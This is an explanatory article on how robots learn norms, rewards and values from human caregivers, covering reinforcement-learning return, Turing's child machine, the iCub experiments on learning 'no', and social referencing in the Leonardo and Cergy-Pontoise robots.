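# Robots acquiring social norms and values from human caregivers

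## Norms, rewards and values: what a robot could learn from a caregiver

Since the early 2000s, researchers have built robots that learn how to behave from people who play the part of a parent, a teacher or a housemate. The person says "no", praises or scolds, pulls a face at an object, or explains a rule, and a learning program changes what the robot does next. The work draws on robotics, machine learning, developmental psychology and moral philosophy. Most of its results are changes in behaviour, and it is a separate and harder question whether any of these robots also came to care about what they learned.

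*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a house-cleaning robot that reaches for an apparently unused mug to carry it to the sink. Someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The paper uses this example to show that a short remark can convey that the mug belongs to Casey, that the robot should not pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

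What the robot learns from the shout depends on how its makers built it to learn, and there are at least four possibilities. It might only associate the mug with a bad internal state, and so avoid it. It might predict that reaching for the mug brings punishment. It might store a rule that it must not pick up other people's things. Or it might come to care, in whatever sense a machine can, about Casey, who expects to find the mug on the table. In all four cases the robot would lower its arm, so video of the scene would not show which of these it had learned.

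### What a norm is

A norm is a standard, shared in a group, of what people may, must or must not do, and the group upholds it by reacting to breaches. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more precisely, for engineers, as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others in the community follow it too. This mutual demand is mainly what distinguishes norms from widespread preferences, such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do but nobody insists on. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people also demand it of each other.

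Malle and colleagues leave sanctions (visible negative responses to a breach) out of their definition of a norm, because a community might have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives sanctions a larger role, because social sanctions and social pressure, which range from disapproving body language to gossip to violence, typically keep norms in place. This difference matters in practice for a robot that learns only from people's reactions, because it cannot learn a norm whose breach draws no reaction.

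A norm also differs from a wish. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, hold that a norm sets a standard of correctness beyond the here and now, that it binds people without physically forcing them, so it must be possible to break, and that it applies to anyone in the same circumstances. A norm usually depends on context too. For example, hitting someone is fine in a boxing match. When the speaker in the kitchen said "Don't", they expressed a wish if they just wanted the robot to keep still for a minute, but applied a norm if nobody in the house may take Casey's mug without asking.

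A prohibition is an utterance or act meant to stop someone from doing something, such as saying "don't" or putting a hand on the robot's arm. Prohibitions can express norms or whims, so a robot could obey every "don't" without knowing any norms.

Evaluative feedback is the praise, blame, reward or punishment that a person gives in response to what the learner did. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) defines it as one agent causing a pleasant or unpleasant experience in another in order to change how the other behaves later. This definition includes a scolding but excludes the prick of a thorn, which has no such purpose.

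Children seem to learn norms in two ways, according to the psychologist Bertram Malle in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). They notice what people regularly do and how strongly others respond when someone departs from it. Other people also teach them directly, by showing, telling and demanding. Malle thinks children go along with this teaching partly because they are so attached to other people's approval. A robot has no such attachment unless an engineer builds in a substitute, usually a numerical reward.

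### Reward, expected return and value

The number is the reward, and a reinforcement learner is a program built to collect as much of it as it can. At each step the learner observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, which may be positive, zero or negative. Nobody tells it which action is right, so it has to find out by trying. What it tries to maximize is the total over time, with later rewards counting for less:

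G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the present action, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, the learner favours immediate rewards, and when it is near 1, later rewards count almost as much. The sum G, called the return, is the total discounted future reward. G cannot be calculated in advance, so many methods keep an estimate of the expected return from a state or an action. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the previous state slightly towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the new state. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another in case it turns out better.

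Suppose that clearing Casey's mug earns the cleaning robot +1 at once, that a scolding worth −5 arrives as r₃, and that leaving the mug alone earns 0. The robot chooses by comparing returns, which include no term for Casey. With γ = 0.9, the return for taking the mug is 1 − 0.81 × 5 = −3.05, so the robot does better to leave it. With γ = 0.2, the return is 1 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.8, so the robot does better to take it. If γ is 0.9 but somebody notices only one time in ten, the expected return is 1 − 0.1 × 4.05, or about 0.6, and the robot again does better to take the mug.

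The technical literature calls expected return "value", which is easily confused with value in the ordinary sense. Expected return is a forecast of future reward, whereas an ordinary value is something an agent cares about for itself, so that it guides choice even when nobody rewards or watches. Malle and colleagues give fairness, freedom and dignity as examples, and note that values typically govern a larger class of actions, across more contexts, than norms do. Ho and colleagues illustrate the technical sense with honey. Someone who finds honey rewarding will learn to "value" opening the jar and walking to the right grocery aisle, because those actions lead to honey. If the shop stops selling it, the "value" of the trip falls, but the person has not given up a value in the ordinary sense.

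Perhaps a reinforcement learner does care about the reward for its own sake. If so, a scolded robot cares about avoiding scolding, and it will respect Casey's property only as long as doing so prevents scolding.

### Four levels

The four robots in the kitchen correspond to four levels at which a learner might take up a norm.

1. Association: the learner links a thing or a word to a good or bad internal state.
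2. Reward-seeking: the learner predicts which actions bring reward or punishment, and chooses accordingly.
3. Knowledge of a rule: the learner stores what it may, must or must not do, and under which conditions, in a form that it can apply to new cases.
4. Valuing: the learner cares about the norm, or about what the norm protects, for its own sake.

A robot's behaviour is evidence of the level at which it has learned, but not proof. For each pair of adjacent levels, there is a situation in which a robot that learned at one level should behave differently from a robot that learned at the other.

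An experiment can distinguish association from reward-seeking if the tutor (the person who teaches the robot) scolds the robot whenever it backs away from the mug, but not when it stays close. A robot that learns only by association will keep backing away, because each scolding happens near the mug and strengthens the robot's negative association with it. A robot that seeks reward will learn that backing away brings the scolding, and will stay close.

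One way to test whether a robot knows a rule is to change a fact that the rule depends on and give no feedback. If the robot is told that Casey has given the mug to Dana, and Dana then asks it to take the mug to the sink, a robot with a rule about ownership can comply at once. Tan and colleagues' robot behaved similarly when it refused to throw away one person's object for a second person, then complied when the second person claimed to own it. A reward-seeker that learned "this mug brings trouble" has to find out by trial that this is no longer true. However, a reward-seeker could also pass the test if its inputs include the owner's name and it has practised with many owners.

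Malle and colleagues argue that programs which learn from rewards, or from observed behaviour alone, generally learn to act in line with human patterns or sanctions without representing any norm. Such a program can express what it has learned only by calling an action "best" in the context, and it cannot recognize that two norms conflict, because it has none to compare. One can therefore test whether a robot represents norms by asking why it acted as it did, or by putting it in a situation where two norms conflict. The stated reason is weaker evidence if the robot runs on a language model, because such a system can recite a rule whether or not the rule governs what it does.

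Malle and colleagues also hold that an agent must know more than a rule to represent a norm. It must know that people in the community follow the rule and demand that others follow it, and to comply with the norm it must act because of those facts. A stored rule against throwing away anything with an owner does not meet this standard because it does not refer to what other people do or expect.

A robot that values a norm should follow it even when it is alone and breaking the norm would help it. Suppose Casey's mug is exactly what the robot needs to finish its task, and no one will see, reward or punish what it does. A robot that only knows the rule can state it correctly and still take the mug, while one that values the norm leaves it. People often act like the second robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants in anonymous cooperation games routinely cooperate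 even when they know they will play only once. Some researchers explain this by internalization, the change by which a norm first upheld by others comes to guide someone without outside pressure. Ho and colleagues describe a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. He keeps writing them after he graduates and the praise stops, because by then they satisfy him. A learner that treated the praise purely as reward would lose the habit, since its estimate of the value of clear sentences would drift back to neutral.

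A robot that values a norm would leave the mug alone when nobody watches, but for nearly every robot in this literature, doing so would not prove that it values the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* observes that people who judge that they ought to do something tend to feel moved to do it, whereas a mathematical or empirical judgment has no such intrinsic link to action. A rule in a robot's database is like the empirical judgment. It has no effect until a programmer connects it to the motors, and then the robot will obey it in an empty room whether it cares or not. Malle, in the Robohub essay, expects that well-built robots will not be selfish and that their goals and their community's norms can be in complete harmony. That would make them pleasant to live with, but it would also remove the conflict of interest that the test relies on.

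Better evidence might come from cases where following the rule would not protect Casey's property. If the mug started to slide off the table, a robot that followed the rule against picking up Casey's things would let it fall, while one concerned for Casey would try to catch it. A visitor might also pocket the mug. People who adopt a norm often become motivated to enforce it on others, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can learn only norms that apply to its own actions.

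Psychologists disagree about whether the levels require different psychological mechanisms. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe a dispute between nativists, who think humans have an innate norm psychology, and radical empiricists, who think children acquire norms through general associative and reinforcement learning. Many positions lie in between. If the empiricists are right, enough learning at the levels of association and reward-seeking could eventually produce knowledge of a rule, and perhaps valuing too. The four levels describe only what a learner has acquired, whichever mechanism produced it.

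### The child machine and developmental robotics

The idea of bringing up a machine is older than any of these robots. Turing (1950) proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank paper, and hoped its simplicity would make it easy to program. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better design. Turing likened this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a way to fix it.

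Turing's plan for the machine included punishment and reward. Whatever happened shortly before a punishment signal had to become less likely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward signal had to become more likely. He noted that these definitions do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. This is learning at the level of reward-seeking, which Turing described before reinforcement learning existed as a field. He taught one such machine a few things, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

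He also thought punishment and reward could be only part of the teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. The same limit applies to the mug. From a scolding alone, the robot learns only that something was wrong. It would need many more scoldings, over many mugs, to learn what "that's Casey's" conveys at once.

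Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels alongside rewards and punishments, so that the teacher could give orders in a language. In his example, the machine accepts as established that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. It derives the order from these two facts, and it is built to start the homework once it has done so. Such a machine would do its homework with nobody in the room, but that would be no reason to think the homework mattered to it.

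Near the end of the paper, Turing raised the possibility of giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Developmental robotics, a field that took shape around 2000, takes a similar approach. Its researchers build robots that start with few abilities and gain more by using their bodies and interacting with people, as infants do. They want to make robots more adaptable and to test theories of how children develop.

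The learners in research on robots and norms vary a good deal. Some are humanoids with a face and hands, some are single robot arms, and some exist only in simulation. More recent ones include software agents that run on language models. The caregivers vary less, and most were adult volunteers who came to a laboratory for a short session with an unfamiliar machine. A child, by contrast, hears "no" for years from the people it depends on.

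## How a humanoid robot learned to say "no" from its tutors

"No" is usually among the first ten words that a child says, although it does not name anything. A child can learn "ball" by hearing the word while looking at a ball, and most robots that learn words do so in the same way. A program links each word to what the robot's cameras and other sensors registered when someone said it, which roboticists call symbol grounding. For "no", there is no object or event for the program to link the word to.

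To teach a robot the word "no", a group at the University of Hertfordshire gave it an internal number that stood for a positive or negative state, and the program stored each new word with that number. Tying a word to this internal state, and not only to what the robot senses, is called affective grounding. The group tried it in two experiments. *Robots That Say "No"* (Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv, 2017) describes the rejection experiment, in which tutors taught a robot that reached for some objects and turned away from others. *Robots Learning to Say "No"* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) describes the prohibition experiment, in which the tutors also had to stop the robot from touching certain objects.

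### Two accounts of where "no" comes from

The psychoanalyst René Spitz proposed in 1957 that children learn to say "no" from their parents' prohibitions. In his account, when a parent's "no" stops a child partway through doing something, the child becomes frustrated and comes to associate that feeling with the word. Later the child identifies with the prohibiting parent, reverses the roles, and says "no" to refuse things.

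The other account starts with the child's refusal. When a toddler pushes a spoon away, a parent may put the refusal into words by saying "No, you don't like that". This is an intent interpretation, a remark that describes what the child seems to feel or want. The psychologist Joanna Ryan suggested in 1974 that such remarks help children learn to express their intentions. Roy Pea, who studied early negation, observed that they often contain a negative word when the child is unhappy or unwilling. The Hertfordshire group therefore concluded that children might get their first "no" from these remarks.

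This second account requires less of the child than Spitz's does. The adult already speaks from the child's point of view, so the child doesn't have to reverse roles and only has to hear the word regularly while in the matching state. The two accounts are compatible, since a child could learn "no" from both kinds of remark.

Testing them required a robot that refused things and reacted badly when stopped, and tutors who would respond to this roughly as parents do.

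### The robot's likes and dislikes

The robot was an iCub, a child-like humanoid, which the researchers introduced to the tutors as Deechee. It faced the tutor across a small table that held five ten-centimetre cardboard cubes. Each cube had the same black-and-white shape, such as a heart or a crescent moon, on every face. The researchers asked the tutors to imagine that Deechee was a child of about two and to teach it about the cubes. They mentioned that it would like some cubes and dislike others, but did not tell the tutors that the experiment was about "no".

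A single number between −1 and 1 represented Deechee's motivation, from negative to positive, with a small band around 0 counting as neutral. For each session, the researchers fixed the value that each cube would produce when the tutor picked it up. They changed these values between sessions so that Deechee liked each cube in two sessions, disliked it in two and was neutral towards it in one. For example, it liked the heart in the first and fourth sessions, disliked it in the second and fifth, and was neutral in the third. Tutors could not know at the start of a session which cubes Deechee would refuse, so they usually offered it every disliked cube at least once.

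The number controlled what Deechee did:

- When the tutor picked up a cube it liked, it smiled and held out its hand, palm upwards.
- When the tutor picked up a cube it disliked, it glanced at the cube, frowned and turned its head away. If the cube was still in front of it, it turned away again, and some tutors thought it was shaking its head.
- When the cube was neutral, it kept a neutral face and looked back and forth between the cube and the tutor.

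In the prohibition experiment, the tutor could also change the number by pushing Deechee's arm back. The robot's sensors detected the resistance, and the program immediately made the number negative. Deechee then frowned and looked at the tutor's face for longer than usual. It did not turn away from the cube, because the researchers had disabled that reaction for negative numbers caused by a push.

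These likes were much simpler than a child's. Deechee liked the heart only because of an entry in a table, and the tutor could not change which cubes the robot liked.

### From the tutor's word to the robot's word

Deechee did all its word learning between sessions. The researchers transcribed the recordings and corrected the timing by hand, because standard speech recognition made too many mistakes with this kind of talk. A program then divided the speech into utterances and picked one word from each, the word that the tutor had stressed most. It measured stress, or prosodic salience, with a simple product:

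salience = pitch × energy × duration

Pitch here is the highest fundamental frequency in the word, energy is the maximum energy of the sound, and duration is how long the word lasted. The program normalized all three before multiplying them.

The program then stored the chosen word with a record of Deechee's state during the utterance. The record included what Deechee was doing, which cube it perceived, whether it saw a face, whether something was resisting its arm, and the motivation number. If the state stayed the same throughout the utterance, the program added one entry to Deechee's vocabulary. If the state changed halfway through, it added two entries for the word, one with each state. The vocabulary started empty for every tutor, so Deechee could say only words that the same tutor had used in an earlier session.

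In the next session, the program searched for a word whenever Deechee reached for, refused or watched a cube. About thirty times a second, it compared the robot's present state with the stored states and returned the word stored with the closest matches, a method called nearest-neighbour retrieval. The rejection experiment used the three closest entries. The program compared only high-level information and the motivation number, because adding every joint reading would have made the matches less reliable.

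Each time the program returned a word, it raised that word's score and lowered the scores of the others. When a word's score reached a threshold, Deechee said it. The program then ignored that word until Deechee said a different one or Deechee's state changed, which kept the robot from repeating itself endlessly. In the rejection experiment, the threshold was lowest when Deechee liked the cube, so it tended to talk most then.

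The program stores examples and links "no" with a negative state if most of the stored examples of "no" carry a negative motivation number. No step works out what "no" means. *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the 2019 paper with a long supplement, describes this as roughly associative learning, also called Hebbian learning, in which things that occur together become linked.

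Suppose the heart cube is forbidden in the first session. Deechee likes it, so it smiles and reaches for it. The tutor pushes Deechee's arm back, which sets the motivation number to −1, and says, while still holding the arm, "No, you can't touch that." The tutor stresses "no", which scores 0.9 for pitch, 0.8 for energy and 0.7 for duration. Multiplied together, these give about 0.50. "Touch" scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.29, and the other words score less. The program keeps only "no", dropping the words for what Deechee may not do. The new entry contains "no", the heart, reaching, resistance to the arm, and −1.

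In the second session, Deechee dislikes the heart. When the tutor picks it up, Deechee's motivation number falls to −1, and it frowns and turns its head away. The stored entry has the same cube and motivation number as this state, but a different behaviour. If two of the three closest entries are "no", "no" gains points with every comparison, and after a moment Deechee says it. An onlooker would take this for an appropriate refusal.

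If the tutor in the first session had said the same words but held the heart out of reach instead of pushing the arm, the motivation number would have stayed at +1. The program would then have stored "no" with the heart, reaching, and +1. In the fourth session, when Deechee likes the heart again, it would smile, hold out its hand for the heart, and say "no".

### The three groups of tutors

Ten tutors took part in the rejection experiment and ten others in the prohibition experiment, with equal numbers of men and women in each. Most were students or university staff, and each received £20 after finishing five sessions of about five minutes. Four of the tutors in the rejection experiment had children, and only two said they had no experience with children.

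In the first three sessions of the prohibition experiment, two or three of the five cubes had coloured dots on the side facing the tutor. The researchers told the tutors that Deechee was not allowed to touch these cubes, showed them how to push its arm back at the wrist or forearm, and asked them to do so whenever it reached for one. In each of these sessions, both the forbidden and the allowed cubes included liked and disliked ones. The last two sessions had no forbidden cubes and followed the same procedure as the rejection experiment, so that the researchers could compare how well the two sets of robots used "no".

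A third group, used for comparison, came from an earlier experiment led by Saunders. Nine tutors had taught the same robot in the same room, but that version had no motivation number and displayed no emotions. Its task was to learn ordinary words for objects and their properties.

### What the tutors said

Saunders's tutors rarely used negation words. Förster and colleagues counted 85 over all the sessions of his experiment, of which one tutor said 60, while three tutors said none. In the prohibition experiment, one in every seven or eight utterances contained a negation word, an increase of 391% over Saunders's experiment. The increase in the rejection experiment was 332%. "No" made up 0.35% of all the words that Saunders's tutors said, 1.79% in the prohibition experiment and 2.39% in the rejection experiment. The tutors also tended to stress it, and only stressed words entered Deechee's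 vocabulary. In the rejection experiment, "no" was the second most frequent stressed word, after "square".

The coders classified the tutors' remarks by function and found 946 negative utterances in the prohibition experiment. Prohibitions were the largest group, with 200 (21%), even though tutors had a reason to use them in only three of the five sessions. Intent interpretations, such as "No, you don't like it", and questions about the robot's state, such as "You don't like it?", each made up 18%. Factual denials, such as telling Deechee that a shape was not a heart, made up 11%.

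Every prohibition also contained a negation word, and in about 60% of them the tutor stressed that word most, compared with 38% of intent interpretations and 42% of the questions. Some tutors responded to Deechee's frown without using a negative, for example by asking why it was sad. The group therefore expected robots that heard prohibitions to use "no" better than those in the rejection experiment.

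Förster and colleagues also take the comparison with Saunders's experiment as support for the claim that having affect or motivation is crucial for learning negation. The comparison shows that tutors say many more negation words to a robot that frowns and refuses things. It is weaker evidence that the learner needs an internal state to attach the word to, because the robot's displays also changed what it heard. One could separate these effects by giving the same recordings to a program that ignores the motivation number and checking whether its "no" fits less often. Tutors in both negation experiments also knew from their instructions that Deechee had likes and dislikes, and the researchers say it is unclear whether this affected how the tutors talked.

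### How well the robot used the word

Coders judged whether each of Deechee's negative utterances fitted the situation. Contrary to the group's prediction, a larger share fitted in the rejection experiment (68% of 84 utterances in the last two sessions) than in the prohibition experiment (30% of 136). Averaging over tutors instead of utterances gives 64–74% for rejection and 28–33% for prohibition, depending on whether one includes tutors whose robots rarely used a negation word. Both versions of the comparison were statistically significant (p = 0.008 and p = 0.013).

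The results varied a lot from tutor to tutor. In the last two sessions of the prohibition experiment, all five negative utterances from one tutor's robot fitted the situation, while none of the five from another's did. A tutor in the rejection experiment guessed how the learning program worked and deliberately talked unnaturally to "win the teaching game".

The judgements are also not very reliable. A second coder checked about a fifth of the utterances, and the two coders' agreement on whether an utterance fitted was κ = 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Förster and colleagues place 0.46 at the very lower end of what researchers generally accept, and the paper on the rejection experiment reports 0.41 for the same judgement. One source of confusion was that when Deechee paused for more than about a second before saying "no", the coders had trouble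 telling what it was responding to. However, neither coder was systematically more generous than the other, and the gap of 38 percentage points is wide enough that better coding would probably still show a gap, even if the exact figures changed.

According to the supplement, coders judged that half of Deechee's 282 negative utterances in the prohibition experiment were fitting. Without the last two sessions, the figure is 100 of 146, or about 68%, compared with 65% for the same sessions of the rejection experiment. So while the forbidden cubes were on the table, the robots in the prohibition experiment did about as well as those in the rejection experiment, and their performance fell only after they were removed.

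A likely reason is that an onlooker would interpret the same "no" differently in the two situations. Toddlers sometimes say "no" to themselves as they reach for something they are not supposed to touch. In the earlier sessions, coders classified 29 of Deechee's utterances as this kind of self-prohibition and judged 25 of them fitting. Deechee had no information about which cubes were forbidden, so it was not prohibiting itself from anything, but a robot that says "no" while reaching for a forbidden cube appears to be doing so. When no cubes are forbidden, the same behaviour looks like a mistake. In the last two sessions, coders classified another 28 utterances as denials of some fact, as if Deechee were telling the tutor that the heart was not a heart, and judged none of them fitting.

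### Why prohibitions taught the word badly

For this program to learn that "no" goes with a negative state, the tutor had to say the word while Deechee was in one. The researchers had assumed that tutors would push the arm back and say "no" at the same time. To find out what they really did, the group lined up the recordings of the tutors' speech with the pressure on the robot's arm and its motivation number. In 46% of cases the tutor did not restrain the arm at all. In 12% the tutor spoke first and pushed afterwards, and in only 18% did the whole utterance fall within a push. The supplement gives the counts behind these percentages:

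| What the tutor did | Cases | State stored with the stressed word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoke without pushing the arm | 143 | Mostly positive |
| Spoke first, then pushed | 36 | Positive |
| Began to speak, then pushed before finishing | 26 | Usually one positive entry and one negative |
| Spoke while pushing | 56 | Negative |
| Other sequences, such as speaking between two pushes | 51 | Mixed |

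The table has 312 cases of prohibitions and general rules such as "You can't have this one", but coders found only 265 such utterances. One tutor accounts for 61 of the 143 cases without a push, although the coders attributed only 42 prohibitions and rules to that tutor. Without this tutor, the share of cases without a push falls from 46% to 34%, and the share in which words and push coincided rises from 18% to 22%, so the coincidence that the program relied on was uncommon either way.

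Intent interpretations were much better timed. Deechee was in a negative state during about two thirds of them in both experiments, and in a positive state during fewer than one in ten. One would expect this from the order of events. The tutor said "You don't like it" because Deechee had frowned, so it was already in a negative state. Tutors used prohibitions when Deechee reached for something, and it reached only for things it liked, so it was in a positive state when it heard the word unless the tutor had grabbed its arm first.

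The prohibition task also took up tutors' time. They produced 173 intent interpretations, compared with 231 in the rejection experiment, and asked fewer questions about what Deechee disliked. Their robots therefore received more badly timed examples of "no" and fewer well-timed ones.

Tutors often held the forbidden cube out of Deechee's reach instead of pushing the robot's arm. This would probably frustrate a toddler, but Deechee did not react, because its program could not register that it had failed to get something. The researchers had built in only one form of frustration, which a push triggered directly.

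The tutors may have felt awkward about touching a robot. If so, the experiment was a poor copy of how parents and children interact, and Spitz could still be right about children. Or people may generally avoid using force on a child when they can move the object instead. Then the mismatch between word and feeling would also occur in real families, and association alone would have trouble explaining how children learn "no" from prohibitions.

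Förster and colleagues could not settle this, because they knew of no studies that recorded the timing of parents' prohibitions in enough detail. They looked at amateur YouTube videos instead. In some, a parent stopped a child with words alone, and the child then became upset. In others, the parent spoke, then quickly held the child back while speaking again. There were too few videos to show which pattern is more common.

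### Three possible repairs

How could a child attach a bad feeling to "no" if the word comes before any restraint? The group offers three possibilities.

The child might learn that resistance fails. After "no" had come with restraint a few times, the child would expect restraint as soon as it heard the word and become frustrated without anyone touching it.

The child might also work this out from the adult's disapproval, which it would hear in the tone of voice. Since it knows from daily experience that adults are stronger and can step in, it could conclude that it will not get its way, even if nobody has restrained it in this situation before.

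Or the adult's angry voice might put the child in a negative state directly, without the child having to reason about anything. This would be emotional contagion, in which one person's emotion spreads to another.

In the first two cases the child becomes upset because it expects not to get what it wants. To expect this, it needs a goal and some estimate of whether its actions will achieve that goal. Deechee's program has neither. It records which words and states occurred together, so it can store that "no" accompanied a positive state but cannot represent that "no" usually comes before failure. Förster and colleagues suggest adding reinforcement learning and explicit goals. They expect this would almost certainly make the robot's "no" fit the situation more often, but they did not test it in the experiments.

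As one way to do this, they propose making Deechee frustrated whenever another agent keeps it from reaching an object within a certain time. This would help with tutors who hold the cube away and keep saying "no", but not with those who say "no" once, at the start of the reach, because the number would still be positive when the program stored the word. In those cases Deechee would have to learn to expect failure from the word itself, which is the first of the three possibilities.

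Emotional contagion would require much less change to the learning program. If an angry tone immediately made the motivation number negative, the negative state would coincide with the negation word, and the program could learn to associate the two. But Deechee would have to process the tone of voice while the tutor was speaking, and the existing system analysed speech only after the session. Contagion would also tie the negative state to the wrong word in about 40% of the prohibitions, because in those the tutor stressed some word other than the negation word.

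The question about children remains open, but data on when parents say "no" could narrow it down. If parents mostly say it when the child is already frustrated, a simple associative learner might be enough. If they usually say it earlier, or if the "no" causes the frustration, either the child learns about the consequences of its actions or the parent's tone of voice affects the child directly. Förster and colleagues suggest distinguishing these two explanations by measuring how long the child takes to show that it is upset after the prohibition, since emotional reactions are presumably faster than inferences.

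### Saying "no" without obeying it

Deechee could not have obeyed a prohibition even if it had learned the word perfectly. It could not hear during the sessions, so a tutor could interrupt its reach with a push but not by saying "no". Learning between sessions added only to its vocabulary. What it reached for still depended on its assigned likes, so it would have reached for a forbidden cube it liked as readily in the third session as in the first.

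Deechee also had no way to find out which cubes were forbidden. The coloured dots faced the tutor, and the researchers changed the forbidden cubes from session to session. Apart from the pushes, Deechee sensed no difference between forbidden and allowed cubes. The coders counted 65 remarks in which tutors stated general rules, but the program kept only one word from each utterance. A rule like "You can't have this one" might enter the vocabulary as "can't", without any record of what Deechee could not do.

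Finally, the program had no concept of self or other. Förster and colleagues explain that the robot therefore did not need the reversal of roles in Spitz's account. A tutor could say "no" to forbid something, and Deechee could later say "no" while refusing something, without the program distinguishing the two speakers. The experiment was therefore only a partial test of Spitz's account. It tested whether prohibitions supply the word and whether the word becomes tied to a negative state, but left out the child's identification with the parent. A child who identifies with a parent can forbid that parent, or a doll, to do something, whereas Deechee could say "no" only because its current state resembled one in which it had heard the word.

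Of the four levels, this is association. When the learning went well, Deechee linked "no" to a negative state, and this link affected only what it said. Deechee did not predict, as a reward-seeking learner might, that reaching for a forbidden cube would lead to a push, and it had no rule about which cubes to leave alone.

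## Taking over a caregiver's likes and fears

Parents influence what their children like and fear, partly through their own reactions to things. Deechee's tutors could not change what it liked, but two research groups, one at MIT and one in France, have built robots that adopt a person's feelings about an object.

Towards the end of their first year, infants who meet something unfamiliar start to look at a parent's face before deciding what to do. Psychologists call this use of another person's emotional reaction social referencing. In the best-known experiment, James Sorce and colleagues (1985) placed one-year-olds on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop just shallow enough to leave the infants unsure whether they could cross. The mother waited on the far side. When she looked happy, 14 of 19 infants crossed, and when she looked afraid, none of 17 did. According to *Learning From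 and About Others* (Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues, 2004), infants seek this guidance mainly when they are uncertain, and the feeling they take over affects how they treat the thing later, even in other settings.

### Leonardo

Leonardo is a humanoid robot about 75 centimetres tall, with an expressive face, from Cynthia Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab. Breazeal and colleagues list four abilities that an infant needs for social referencing. The infant must understand what the adult's face expresses, evaluate things for itself, work out what the adult is reacting to, and connect the adult's feeling with that thing. They designed Leonardo to acquire a version of each ability, in that order.

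Leonardo learns to interpret faces by copying them, a skill it picks up in simple imitation games with a person. Software tracks 22 points on the person's face, and the robot searches through combinations of its own facial movements for the closest match. The programmers also linked the robot's expressions to emotions, so when Leonardo copies a frown, its internal state becomes negative. They took the idea from experiments in which people who posed an expression came to feel the matching emotion. A simple associative program then links the sight of the frown to the negative state that Leonardo is in while copying it.

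The MIT Media Lab's web page *Leonardo* explains that the robot's program represents a feeling by its valence (positive or negative) and arousal (high or low), and can estimate both from the average pitch of a person's speech and how much its energy varies. A soothing tone puts Leonardo in a positive state without any learning, much like the emotional contagion that the Hertfordshire group later suggested for Deechee.

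Next, Leonardo has to find the referent, the thing the person is reacting to. It uses the direction of people's heads to estimate where they are looking. The program keeps the referent separate from whatever Leonardo is looking at, because Leonardo has to look away from a toy to see the person's reaction to it. Without this separation, Leonardo would attach the feeling to the person's face.

The program picks the referent by a running vote. At each time step, an object gains x votes if the robot or the person is looking at it, and loses y votes if neither is. It also loses z votes if either is looking at a different object. The researchers set x, y and z by trial.

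Suppose x is 2 and y and z are both 1. Leonardo and the person look at a new toy for ten steps, which gives it 20 votes, and then look at each other for six steps, which leaves it with 14. If the person frowns now, Leonardo takes the frown as a reaction to the toy. If the person instead glances at a phone for three steps while Leonardo watches their face, the toy still leads by 8 votes to 6. After a fourth step, the phone leads by 8 to 6, and Leonardo would take any frown as a reaction to the phone.

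An unfamiliar object makes the robot Leonardo uncertain, so it looks at the person's face. Its program infers a feeling from the person's expression and tags the object with that feeling. When Leonardo encounters the object again, the tag brings back the feeling. Leonardo then tends to explore the object or play with it if the feeling is positive, and to avoid it or push it away if the feeling is negative.

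### A robot whose tutors copy its face

Sofiane Boucenna, Philippe Gaussier and colleagues at the University of Cergy-Pontoise wanted to know how much of this a robot could learn with less built in. They used a robot head that could make facial expressions and an arm that could reach for objects. In *Development of joint attention and social referencing* (2011), Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister claim that their robot learned some complex tasks "without knowing that the other is an agent".

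The group started by asking how babies learn to recognize facial expressions such as sadness when nobody tells them what the expressions mean. *Imitation as a Communication Tool for Online Facial Expression Learning and Recognition* presents a mathematical model showing that if a baby learns by linking what it does and feels to what it sees, its parents must imitate its expressions. A smiling baby then usually sees a smile and can link it to its own state.

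In the experiments, the robot head made standard expressions and a person imitated them, while a simple neural network learned to recognize the person's face. Standard associative learning of this kind uses the delta rule, which changes the strength w of a link by

Δw = ε × x × (s − ŝ)

Here x is 1 if the robot sees a certain feature, such as upturned lips, and 0 if it does not. The robot's actual internal state is s, its prediction of that state from what it sees is ŝ, and ε sets how fast it learns. Suppose ε is 0.5, a happy state counts as 1, and upturned lips are the only feature. Each time a person mirrors the robot's smile, the prediction moves half of the remaining distance to 1, from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

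The robot can then learn about objects in the same way. If a person smiles while the robot sees a new object, the smile puts the robot in a positive state, which the robot links to the object. The robot later reaches for the object, or withdraws its arm if the person had looked angry. Boucenna, Andry and Gaussier (2016), in *Mirroring*, call this stage "double mirroring". The person has already mirrored the robot, and now the robot uses the person's expressions to regulate its own behaviour.

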